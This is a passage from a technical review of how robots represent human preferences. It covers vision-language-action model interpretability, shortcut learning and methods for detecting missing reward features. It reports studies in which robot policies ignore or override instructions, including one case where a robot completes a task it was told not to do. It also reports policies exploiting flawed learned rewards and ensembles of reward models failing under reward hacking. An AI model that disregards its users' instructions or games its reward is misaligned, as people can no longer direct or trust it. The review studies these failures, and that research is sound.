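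This measure is stricter than ψ because it doesn't fit a map between the two representations. In the mug example, a robot that represents (x₂, x₁) has the person's features in a different order. Over the four states, the average distance between its vectors and the person's is 4 both for matching inputs and for all pairs, so it scores −1, the same as if the vectors were unrelated. This strictness makes sense when one agent has to use the other's vectors directly, but it would be a poor test for a robot that can learn a translation.

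Measuring semantic alignment also requires expressing a person's representation in numbers, which nobody can do. *Pragmatic alignment* avoids this by having each agent classify inputs from the other's encodings and averaging the accuracy in both directions. With people, researchers can measure success on a shared task instead. But two different representations can lead to the same decisions, so there may be some misalignment despite a good score.

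Tucker and colleagues also train agents to adopt a partner's representation. The agents learn from labelled examples of the task, a few inputs paired with the partner's encodings, and a larger set of the partner's encodings without their inputs. With images of handwritten digits, agents needed as few as eight paired examples to learn whether the partner grouped the images by digit or by odd and even. In studies with hundreds of online workers, people understood the trained agents well enough to do well on joint tasks and predict when the agents would fail. The measures are for classification, so applying them to a robot's movements would require a different shared task.

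### How embeddings score

| Desideratum | Self-supervised embedding | Embedding trained on human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (D1) | Uncertain. Depends on whether the proxy task needs the details people care about. | Better, if the queries vary every relevant feature. Preference rankings may preserve little beyond the reward. |
| Minimal (D2) | Short by design, but the entries may encode irrelevant details. | Also short, and the judgements give the network a reason to drop what people ignore. |
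| Easy to recover φ_H from (D3) | Poor for the simulated arm, better in the simple grid. | Good with enough simulated answers. Moderate with real people and two known features. |
| Interpretable (D4) | Low, because the entries have no names. | Low, although examples can show what the network treats as similar. |

The human-supervised results in the SIRL study required 1,000 answers to teach two features. At 20 seconds per answer, that would be about five and a half hours of work, though many users and tasks could share the resulting embedding. Feature traces took ten guided movements per feature, but someone had to know which features to teach.

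The survey gives both types of embedding the same interpretability rating and says they may make sense to the system's designer. An ordinary user could still learn something from examples. Given a path that kept the cup on its side and stayed far from the laptop, SIRL picked out other paths that did both, even though they crossed the grid differently. A user who saw the robot group two paths that differed in an important way could tell that its embedding was wrong. They wouldn't know which of the embedding's six numbers to change, but they could answer more queries about similar paths.

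## What do end-to-end robot models represent?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Nobody lists or teaches the features it uses. Researchers have found quantities inside these networks that people would recognise, such as speed, height and how much of a task remains. But the networks often don't use the information they contain to choose movements. Several mostly ignore the instruction when the scene already suggests what to do, and some use the camera angle to infer which task to perform.

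### From images and words to movement

A VLA is built around a vision-language model, a network that has already learned to relate pictures to text. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe two VLAs that they consider state of the art, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. π0.5 works roughly like this:

1. An image encoder with 400 million parameters turns each camera picture into a series of vectors.
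2. A language model with 2.6 billion parameters processes these vectors together with the instruction. At each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the vectors take in information from one another.
3. A network with 300 million parameters, the *action expert*, draws on the result and produces a short sequence of movements.

The action expert learns by *flow matching*. In training, it receives a mixture of the demonstrated movement x₁ and random noise x₀:

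x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

The network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. If the demonstrated value is 2 and the noise is −1, their mixture at t = 0.5 is 0.5 and the correct prediction is 3. To produce a movement, the network starts from pure noise and follows its predictions in small steps.

This objective only measures how closely the network reproduces the demonstrations, so the network can rely on anything in the images that predicts them.

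### Does pre-training change the verdict?

In their survey, Bobu and colleagues classed end-to-end learning as the identity representation, which is complete if the cameras capture what matters, but huge and opaque. There is some reason to revise this view for a VLA, because its language model has learned from text and pictures in which people describe laptops, spills and much else. Each of its inner layers is also a candidate for φ_R, and researchers can test what that layer contains.

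The inner layers are large, though. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied a version of π0.5 whose action expert plans 50 movements at a time. With 1,024 numbers for each movement, one layer holds 51,200 numbers, slightly more than a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. Averaging across the 50 movements would leave only 1,024 numbers, but it can destroy information the robot needs. When Grant and colleagues replaced the activations with reconstructions built from such averages, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

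Newer models may do better. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) report that π0.7, a larger system, generalises better because of changes to its data, architecture and training. But most of the evidence about what VLAs represent comes from π0, π0.5 and other models that outside researchers can inspect.

### Human concepts that survive robot training

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for words inside π0. Each layer of the network includes a feed-forward step whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

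output = Σ_i f_i(x)·w_i

The weights f_i depend on the input x, but the vectors w_i are fixed. These vectors are in the same space as the network's final output, so researchers can work out which words each one would make more likely. For example, one vector in PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0 is built on, makes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely.

The researchers sampled ten vectors from each layer of both models and checked whether at least four of a vector's top 30 words had something in common. Such patterns were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma, even though robot training had optimized π0 only to produce actions.

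A concept could survive in the network without being used. To test this, Häon and colleagues used *steering*, which means changing a network's internal values while it runs to see what happens. They chose vectors whose top words were related to a concept such as "slow" and set those vectors' weights to a fixed value. In simulation, OpenVLA, an older VLA, moved the arm 28% further on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones, although the effect ranged from almost nothing to large.

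On a real arm running a version of π0, the "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" vectors made little difference. The speed result is weaker than it sounds because the arm carried out the unsteered movements while the researchers recorded what the steered network would have done at each step. They had also trained the model on demonstrations that varied in height and speed, so it had already learned to vary both.

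Even so, this is decent evidence that a VLA can connect the meaning of a word to a way of moving. In the mug task, closeness to a laptop would be a harder test than height, because the network would have to relate the robot's movement to an object that could be anywhere on the desk.

### Reading a quantity and changing it

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, fitted linear probes to π0.5 to predict task progress, defined as the share of the time remaining (1 at the start, 0 at the end). A probe on the first layer of the language model predicted it with an R² of 0.95. To check that flexible probes weren't just memorising, the researchers also trained them on shuffled labels, and these probes did much worse.

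They distinguish three claims about a quantity:

- It is *weakly decodable* if a probe can read it from data like those used to fit the probe.
- It is *strongly decodable* if the same probe still gives the right value after someone changes the inputs that the quantity depends on.
- It is *steerable* if changing its value inside the network changes the robot's actions as a real change would.

Progress passed the first test easily. For the second, the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, while showing the network the same images. A robot that is moving the pear has made no progress with the apple, but the probe's output hardly changed. They then trained another probe at a deeper layer, using examples with swapped instructions labelled as no progress. This probe's output changed with the instruction, but its R² was only 0.33. The paper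 counts this as strong decodability, which seems generous because its definition rules out retraining the probe.

For the third test, they edited the activations. If a probe has weights w and a constant b, so that it reads w·z + b from activations z, then adding

Δ·w / ‖w‖²

to z changes the reading by exactly Δ. The researchers shifted progress by 0.2 at the first layer. Probes at later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions didn't come to resemble those from later in the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe this negative result as narrow, because they tried one direction, at one layer, with one strength.

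A quantity can be readable from a network's layer even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, closeness to the laptop and task progress, and the later layers calculate the arm's movement from progress alone. A linear probe can recover closeness from that layer with no error, but the arm will still carry coffee straight over the keyboard. Changing the closeness value will change the probe's reading without changing the arm's movement.

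The earlier bound on reward error doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a robot that fits new weights to its representation and plans with the resulting reward. In a trained VLA, the later layers already fix how much each quantity affects the robot's actions. A good linear-recovery score on a VLA's activations therefore means someone could probably build a suitable reward from them, but it doesn't show that the VLA acts on the concept.

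Information that a model does not use can still be useful to an observer. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the probe's estimate of the robot's progress with the progress expected by that time, and used the gap to flag runs in which blur, noise or an obstruction had stalled the robot.

### Breaking activations into features

A probe finds only concepts that a researcher chose to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns, without labels, to rebuild each set of activations from a small selection of fixed directions, called features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) expanded 4,096 activations of OpenVLA into 32,768 possible features, of which about 64 were active at a time.

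Researchers can name a feature in a language model by reading the texts that activate it. A robot's output is movement, so Jin and colleagues looked for features whose activity changed at events such as grasping or releasing an object. A program found key points in the gripper's path and grouped similar ones. The researchers then switched off the highest-ranked features one at a time and measured how often the robot succeeded in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms.

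| Where the feature was | No feature removed | Event-linked feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, language model, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

The event-linked features clearly matter in OpenVLA. The collapse in π0.5's action expert is less informative, because removing features that were merely very active did just as much damage. Amplifying features was less disruptive. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and another feature raised the lift height by 7.2 centimetres on a different task, with every trial successful. One of the two features came from the random sample, so the ranking wasn't needed to find it. The researchers acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

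Their checks also exposed a second problem with recovery scores. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder reproduced 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but when the researchers replaced the real activations with its reconstruction, the success rate fell from 68% to zero. Behaviour can evidently depend on the remaining 0.1%, which barely affects the score. OpenVLA chooses each of the seven numbers in an action from 256 possible values, and Jin and colleagues think that small errors shifted these choices and then accumulated.

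### When does the instruction matter?

Grant and colleagues tested five VLAs, plus a robot policy without language as a control. In one experiment, they removed the instruction. The table gives success rates for two sets of LIBERO tasks. The scene usually makes the task clear in the first set but leaves several goals open in the second.

| Model | Clear scene, correct instruction | Clear scene, no instruction | Open goal, correct instruction | Open goal, no instruction |
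|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

The fifth model, SmolVLA, behaved differently. On the clear scenes, it succeeded 89.2% of the time with the instruction and never without it.

In all five models, a linear probe could identify the type of instruction from the activations with over 99% accuracy. The probe could therefore detect when OpenVLA-OFT's instruction was missing, but the robot nearly always did the task anyway. That might be a sensible guess when the scene allows only one obvious task. It is harder to defend π0.5 completing the task in 29 of 30 trials when the instruction was *not* to do it.

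Bhardwaj and colleagues saw something similar with a version of π0.5 trained to put fruit on a plate. When they changed the instruction to name a different fruit in the scene, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten trials. When they kept the instruction but swapped the positions of two fruits, the robot grasped the named fruit in only 3 of 18 trials. A user who tells such a robot to keep the coffee away from a laptop can't assume that the instruction will affect the robot's path, even if a probe can read the instruction from the network.

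Grant and colleagues also recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while it attempted another. π0.5 then followed the recorded task's movements 99.6% of the time, compared with 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5. In tests on a physical arm, they moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the models store movements tied to fixed coordinates.

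This experiment supports a narrower conclusion. In π0.5, the researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every position and time step, which is close to replaying the recorded movements. The result suggests that those layers encode where to move rather than a goal like "pick up the cup". But when the researchers left the activations alone, the physical arm went to the object's new position, so the complete policy could use what it saw. Tests without inserted activations provide better evidence of fixed coordinates. Zhou and colleagues (2025), whose results Grant and colleagues cite, moved the objects in LIBERO slightly and found that OpenVLA and π0 failed every task.

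Goal information does affect behaviour in some places in these models. When Grant and colleagues gave the robot no instruction, they could still make it choose the right goal in four of the five VLAs by editing the activations where the instruction would have been. Edits for the wrong task didn't have this effect.

Wulff and Cangelosi examined wording in more detail by altering instructions from LIBERO. They then used *activation patching*, which copies activations from a run with the original instruction into a run with the altered one, to see which layers affect the predicted movement. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had a large effect in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Synonyms had little effect, as one would hope, but replacing an object's name with something absent from the scene also had comparatively little effect. The study measured errors against the original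 demonstrations, so the results show that words influence the movement, but not that the models interpret them correctly.

Reversing directions in GR00T N1.7 also hardly changed its activations according to centred kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity measure described earlier, despite the large effect on movement. Two representations can therefore be almost identical by CKA and still lead to the arm moving to different plates.

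### How large datasets create shortcuts

The largest open collection of robot data, Open X-Embodiment, has over a million episodes, so a shortage of data doesn't explain these failures. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, attribute them to how the collection is put together. It combines datasets from many laboratories, but each dataset has little variety and the scenes hardly overlap between laboratories. In one simulated test, three policies trained on the collection were instructed to put a spoon on a towel but reached for a can of Coke instead. The two tasks came from different datasets, and the policies apparently selected the task based on how the scene looked.

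Let *u* be what matters for the task, such as the object, and *v* something irrelevant, such as the camera angle. Xing and colleagues measure the link between them as

Ī(u, v) = 2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

where I is mutual information and H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no objects and no camera angles, they show that

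Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies, for objects and angles in each dataset. If each laboratory uses one object and one angle, C is 0 and Ī is 1. With five of each, used equally often, C is about 9.3 and Ī falls to 0.30.

This fall overstates how much variety helps. The camera angle still reveals which laboratory an image came from, so I(u, v) is one bit in both cases, and only the denominator has grown. With ten objects in total, the angle narrows the choice to five and the policy must use something else to decide among them. To remove the remaining bit, the datasets have to overlap. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit for this case:

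Ī ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − O)

where O runs from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap.

As written, this limit can't hold for every pair of datasets. Suppose both laboratories use the same two objects and the same two angles, but the first uses object 1 in 90% of its episodes and angle 1 in 90%, while the second uses each of them in 10%. All the objects and angles are shared, so O is 4 and the limit is 0, but the true value of Ī is 0.32. The limit seems to hold only when the data are spread evenly. In practice, a few episodes from another camera would count as full overlap but leave much of the shortcut in place.

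Xing and colleagues trained π0 on a real arm with two objects, each filmed from its own camera position, and then swapped the positions. After the swap, the robot succeeded 20% of the time and often did the task that had been paired with that camera position in training. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both positions, raised the success rate to 75% and eliminated this shortcut, although the robot still hadn't seen either original object from the other position. Generating artificial views from the other position raised the success rate to 55%.

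More variety can also make a model generalize worse. When the researchers increased the number of camera angles in simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, a small VLA's success on new combinations of task and angle dropped to zero.

### Same data, different language models

Whether a robot follows the instruction depends on its pre-training on language and images as well as on the data. Gerigk and colleagues trained several VLAs on the same two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own angle, and then swapped the angles. SmolVLA took no shortcuts, but it became highly prone to them when the researchers replaced its vision-language model with PaliGemma, the one inside π0. A version with Qwen2.5-VL also took many shortcuts, even though that model had the best average benchmark scores of the vision-language models they tried. Choosing the model that understands pictures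 best therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow the instruction.

To find out where the shortcut enters, Gerigk and colleagues defined the *action margin*. Take the final-layer activations h for a swapped combination, the average activations c_task for the instructed task in training, and the average c_cue for the task that went with this camera angle:

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

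If h is 3 units from c_task and 1 from c_cue, and the two averages are 4 apart, then m is 0.5. A positive value means the network is closer to doing the wrong task. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, m closely tracked how often the robots took the shortcut (a rank correlation of 0.83). It probably predicts behaviour better than a probe's accuracy would, because it compares the states from which the network produces its action, while a probe's accuracy measures whether information is present somewhere in the network.

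The researchers then blocked attention to the images or to the instruction at one layer at a time. Visual information pushed the activations towards the shortcut in the early layers of all three models they examined. In SmolVLA, the instruction pushed them back in later layers, but in the shortcut-prone models it had little effect or also pushed them towards the shortcut.

Their remedy, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier during training that predicts the task from the visual vectors. The visual part of the network learns to make the classifier fail, so the vectors contain less information about the task and the policy relies more on the instruction. The method improved performance on new combinations and often eliminated the shortcuts, in simulation and on real robots.

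### Training the representation directly

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) introduces DILL, a method that changes what the policy represents. DILL makes copies of each clip with a different camera angle, background, lighting or image quality. One encoder learns to give all the copies of a clip similar embeddings, and another learns to capture the alterations. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's embedding of the next few frames and to keep the second encoder's information out of its representation of the current observation. It uses both the prediction and this representation to choose its action.

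In a test with swapped camera angles, the same VLA without DILL never completed the instructed task and usually did the other one. With DILL, it succeeded 58% of the time and did the wrong task about 5% of the time. The next table shows success rates on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the images in LIBERO tasks.

| Model | Original images | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Average of the four changes |
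|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILL | 81.6% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 68.7% | 69.1% |
| Same VLA and altered clips, without DILL | 82.0% | 39.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 6.3% | 38.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% | 57.7% |

The methods in the first two rows used the same altered clips for training, so the gain of 31 percentage points comes from how DILL uses them. Compared with OpenVLA-OFT, DILL did far better when the camera moved, but worse on the original images and when the lighting or background changed.

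DILL also requires some of the human effort that end-to-end learning was meant to avoid, because designers have to choose the alterations, as they do in contrastive learning. Varying the lighting, for example, would be wrong for someone who wants the robot to carry coffee more slowly in the dark.

### How VLAs score

| Desideratum | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Complete (D1) | Good in principle for anything the cameras can see. VLAs contain some human concepts that nobody listed, but researchers have mostly tested simple ones, such as speed, height and progress. |
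| Minimal (D2) | Poor. A single layer can hold tens of thousands of numbers, and these include camera angles and backgrounds that can displace the instruction. DILL and task scrubbing reduce the problem. |
| Easy to recover φ_H from (D3) | Mixed. Linear probes read some quantities well, but these studies didn't measure recovery error for the features that a particular person cares about. |
| Interpretable (D4) | Low for users. Researchers can read and sometimes steer individual quantities, but the meaning of most features is unclear. |

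The survey's conclusion therefore still largely holds, although pre-training has made the contents of these networks easier to relate to human concepts than raw pixels are. All four desiderata describe what a representation contains and how easily people can access it. That is most of what a designer needs to know about a feature set with a separately learned reward, because the reward's weights show how much each feature counts. A VLA has no such list of weights, so it could score well on all four desiderata and still act without taking the laptop into account.

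## How can misalignment be detected?

A robot can detect some missing features by checking whether any reward it can express explains what the person does. It can also look for features that the demonstrations left unclear and ask about them. People can watch for mistakes, but they often can't work out the cause without help. All of these methods can miss misalignment, and a robot that lacks a feature can even be more confident than one with complete features. The alignment score ψ from Bobu and colleagues can't be used to detect misalignment, because calculating it requires φ_H, the human's representation.

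### When no reward explains the person's behaviour

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and the person pushes it away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance to the person, but it does have one for height. Because the push also lowers the arm slightly, the robot learns to carry cups lower. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes this failure and proposes a check for it.

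The check uses β, which represents how reliable the person is in the Boltzmann model. Designers usually fix β in advance. Here the robot estimates it together with the weights θ:

p(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β·θ·Φ(τ)), with ‖θ‖ = 1

The weights need a fixed length because doubling them all and halving β would give the same predictions. The robot assigns a probability to every pair of θ and β, and updates these probabilities after each demonstration. If some set of weights explains the demonstration well, the robot will infer a high β for it. If the behaviour looks almost random under every set of weights, β will be low for all of them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the robot stop and ask for clarification if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ.

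This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so for pushes the robot uses an estimate:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, k is the number of directions it can have, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The estimate is low when much of the person's effort did not change those features. The table shows an invented example with two directions and a robot whose only feature is height.

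| What the person wants | Sideways push | Downward push | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup lower, pushes carefully | 0.5 | 3 | 9.25 | 9 | 4 |
| Cup further from their body | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Cup lower, pushes clumsily | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 0.11 |

The robot compares β̂ with values from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. This gives a probability that one of its features explains the new push. When that probability is low, the robot learns less from the push. In the second row, this prevents it from learning a false preference about height. In the third row, it makes the robot discount a correction it could have understood.

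### Tests with pushes and demonstrations

In the first experiment, 12 people each pushed a real robot arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from them, or the angle of the cup. The researchers calculated β̂ with different features removed from the robot's list. The estimate was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

Another 12 people then taught the robot during four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, the check brought its path closer to the intended one than a standard learner's (p = 0.001). In the other two, the check made no detectable difference. Participants noticed less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they didn't think the robot understood them or did the task any better. This makes sense, because the check can stop the robot from learning the wrong thing but can't supply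 the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the robot follows a test of this kind by asking for feature traces.

The 2020 paper also tests demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's representation included efficiency, height above the table and closeness to a laptop.

| Participants' aim | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
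|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Avoid their own body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| Avoid their own body, from another starting position | No | High confidence that some people were avoiding the laptop |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

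In the third case, some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot had an explanation that fit them well but was wrong. In the fourth case, the robot's feature added up the height at every point on the path, so the ideal path dropped straight to the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot treated as noise.

### A careless person or a missing feature?

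A robot's confidence can also be misleading. In the earlier example with two desks, a robot that represents only height wrongly infers that the person likes height at the desk with a laptop, and correctly infers the opposite at the other desk. Its confidence (β) is 2 for the wrong conclusion and 1 for the right one.

If the robot combines equal numbers of answers from both desks, β falls to about 0.3, which would be a useful warning. But a careless person who picked the higher path 57% of the time at either desk would produce the same value. The robot can't tell these two people apart from pooled answers, however many it collects, so it has to compare the desks. The careless person's mistakes don't depend on the desk, whereas the other person's choices reverse from one desk to the other. About 14 answers, half from each desk, would on average make the reversal twenty times as likely as carelessness.

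Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, and that only more varied input can solve this. Their method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a poor model of how people make choices. Both problems get worse as the reward model becomes more flexible, because some reward will then fit almost any demonstration. For example, the method would probably not have detected a problem with Tien and colleagues' reward networks, which predicted preferences well but mostly produced policies that failed. The method is best suited to robots with short feature lists.

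### When several networks agree

For flexible networks, a common alternative is to train several on the same data from different random starting points. Researchers treat disagreement within this group, called an *ensemble*, as a sign that the data don't determine the answer. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that an ensemble helped in a small simulated environment. Single networks gave spuriously high rewards in situations outside the training data, and new policies trained on those rewards could exploit them. With an ensemble of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the one originally trained alongside the reward.

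Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement. In the kitchen where the laptop always sits at the table's edge, any weights with w_a + w_b = 1 fit the data. Because *a* and *b* are always equal there, gradient descent changes both weights equally and preserves the difference between them. Three models that start with differences of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 will end with w_a at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In the new kitchen, all three will give a score of about 0.5 beside the laptop, even if the person's own score is 1. If the starting differences had been −1, 0 and 1, the scores would have been 0, 0.5 and 1, and the ambiguity would have been obvious. How much the models disagree therefore depends partly on how an engineer initialised them.

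Research on language models shows a similar problem at a larger scale. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed about equally well on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Models from the same pre-training run tended to overestimate the same outputs, so an ensemble of them was not diverse enough. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that even separately pre-trained models share some failures. It also cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that choosing training questions by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

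These results may not carry over to robots, but VLAs fine-tuned from the same vision-language model could easily share errors too. If no member of an ensemble receives any information about the laptop, they can all infer that the person likes their coffee carried high.

### Asking about features that varied

The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* looks for a different gap, where it has the right feature but the demonstrations don't show how much it matters. Merker and colleagues assume that people keep a feature fairly constant when they are paying attention to it. If a person keeps the mug upright in every demonstration but moves it past the laptop at widely varying distances, they were probably paying attention to the mug's tilt and not to its distance from the laptop.

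For each feature, the robot calculates the variance across n demonstrations:

σ_i² = Σ_j (φ_i(τ_j) − φ̄_i)² / (n − 1)

where φ̄_i is the feature's average. What counts as a large variance differs between features, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to each possible combination of features and record the variances that result. The robot then finds the set of neglected features that best explains what it observed. Suppose the variance in laptop distance is 6 times as likely if the person neglected the laptop as if they attended to it, and the variance in tilt is 10 times as likely if they attended to tilt. If the robot starts with even odds, the probability of neglect is 6/7 for the laptop and 1/11 for tilt. The most probable explanation is that the person neglected only the laptop, at 78%.

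The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle the laptop and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns the weights, it treats the original demonstrations as reliable only about tilt and the new ones as reliable only about the laptop.

Merker and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm carrying coffee, with four relevant features: tilt, height, distance to the laptop and distance to the person. Simulated people gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more in response to the robot's requests. When the neglected feature was tilt or either of the distances, the robot learned faster and ended up behaving better than one that asked about random features. Neglecting height did less damage to begin with, because paths that were good on the other three features tended to be low anyway. When two features were neglected, the size of the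 advantage depended on which two.

The researchers then added four distractor features, the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. Eight features allow 256 sets of neglected features, compared with 16 for four, so GPT-5.2 first removed the ones that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary. The method still matched or beat random requests in every combination. But the simulated people either attended to a feature or ignored it completely, as the detection method assumes. Real people's attention is less clear-cut and can drift within a single demonstration.

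### What happened with real people

In the user study, 12 people guided a real Franka arm to give demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after seeing the robot's own attempt, or after being told which feature the robot was unsure about. Each participant gave three demonstrations per condition for each of two neglected features, for a total of 216. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of initial demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the best possible.

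| | No guidance | Robot showed its attempt | Robot named the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload rating | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only condition that improved the reward, and it did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001). The gain was small and depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the reward worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. That weighting is justified only if the robot knows what the person was attending to, which it does when it has just asked. The explanation therefore seems to have helped mainly because the robot knew how to interpret the demonstrations,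 rather than because they were much better. Workload and preference did not differ significantly.

The request was also ambiguous. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" to mean a safe working distance, and others kept the arm as far away as they could. As a result, participants differed more from one another on the named feature than they did in the other conditions.

The study didn't test detection, because the robot always named the feature neglected in the initial demonstrations. The researchers also told participants that all four features mattered, so none of them could be indifferent to a feature.

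### Does wide variation mean neglect?

Someone who doesn't care about the laptop will also pass it at varying distances. Merker and colleagues use the language model to filter out features that don't matter to the person in advance, but the model would keep the laptop even if this person plans to throw theirs away. The robot would then still ask for demonstrations that focus on the laptop. A cooperative person might steer well clear of it, and the robot would treat those paths as reliable evidence of a preference that the person doesn't have. The paper suggests a better procedure, in which the robot first asks whether the feature matters.

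Demonstrations can also vary widely on a feature the person cares about. Suppose someone wants the mug to stay at least 0.3 metres from the laptop but doesn't care how much farther away it is. Their demonstrations pass the laptop at 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9 metres. The variance is 0.076, which is large for distances across a desk, although every path did what the person wanted. If the robot instead measures closeness as 0.3 metres minus the distance, or as zero when the mug is farther away than that, all three values are zero and so is the variance. The same demonstrations can therefore look careless or consistent depending on how an engineer defined the feature.

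Low variance can be equally misleading. If the laptop always sits 0.2 metres from the shortest path, a person who never thinks about it will pass it at nearly the same distance every time. The robot may then conclude that the person was attending to the laptop, and so never ask about it.

### Why watching the robot is not enough

People might notice problems that the robot can't, but a failure has many possible causes. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that learned to fetch mugs in a factory where all the mugs were ceramic or metal. In a user's home, it crashes into the coffee table while fetching a glass mug. The user could reasonably blame the table or the mug's position, and has no particular reason to suspect the mug's material.

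In a pilot study, the researchers asked five people to name, unaided, the properties that mattered in simulated tasks. None did better than chance. Two listed extra properties to be safe, because they didn't know what would affect the robot. The other three left some out because they didn't imagine how the scene might change. For example, when told to put an object on a blue pan, they listed the target's colour but not its shape, since it was already a pan. The sample was tiny, but participants in the Franka study had similar trouble. After watching the robot's attempt, they frequently misidentified the feature it needed help with.

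Watching a robot also doesn't reveal misalignment when the robot behaves well for the wrong reason. For example, one robot avoided a phone only because the phone was next to a laptop.

### Showing what would have changed the outcome

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues' method helps the user by showing a *counterfactual*, a version of the same scene in which the robot would have succeeded:

1. The robot fails, and the user demonstrates the right behaviour once.
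2. A program edits the scene, for example by changing the mug's material, and runs the robot's policy on each edited version. It looks for the smallest number of changes that makes the robot's actions match the user's to within a tolerance ε at every step.
3. The user sees the failure next to the successful version and says whether the changed property should matter for the task.
4. If it shouldn't, the program copies the user's demonstration with every available version of that property, and the robot trains on the copies.

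The third step is necessary because the program can find out that glass confuses the robot, but not whether the user counts a glass object as a mug.

The researchers tested this with 20 people, only 10% of whom had worked with machine learning, in two simulated navigation tasks and one simulated manipulation task. Participants identified the cause of failure significantly more accurately with counterfactuals than from the robot's behaviour alone (p < 0.001 in all three tasks). The benefit was largest in the manipulation task, which had the most possible causes. When the goal did depend on the changed property, as in "go to the blue object", participants correctly said so 79% of the time. They were therefore not simply approving whatever the program suggested.

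The method requires a list of the properties that might matter and software that can edit them realistically. In the study, an ideal demonstrator supplied the demonstrations that users would have to give at home. The search tries every option, so the computation required grows quickly. A single object with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours allows 108 changes to one property and 2,240 changes to both.

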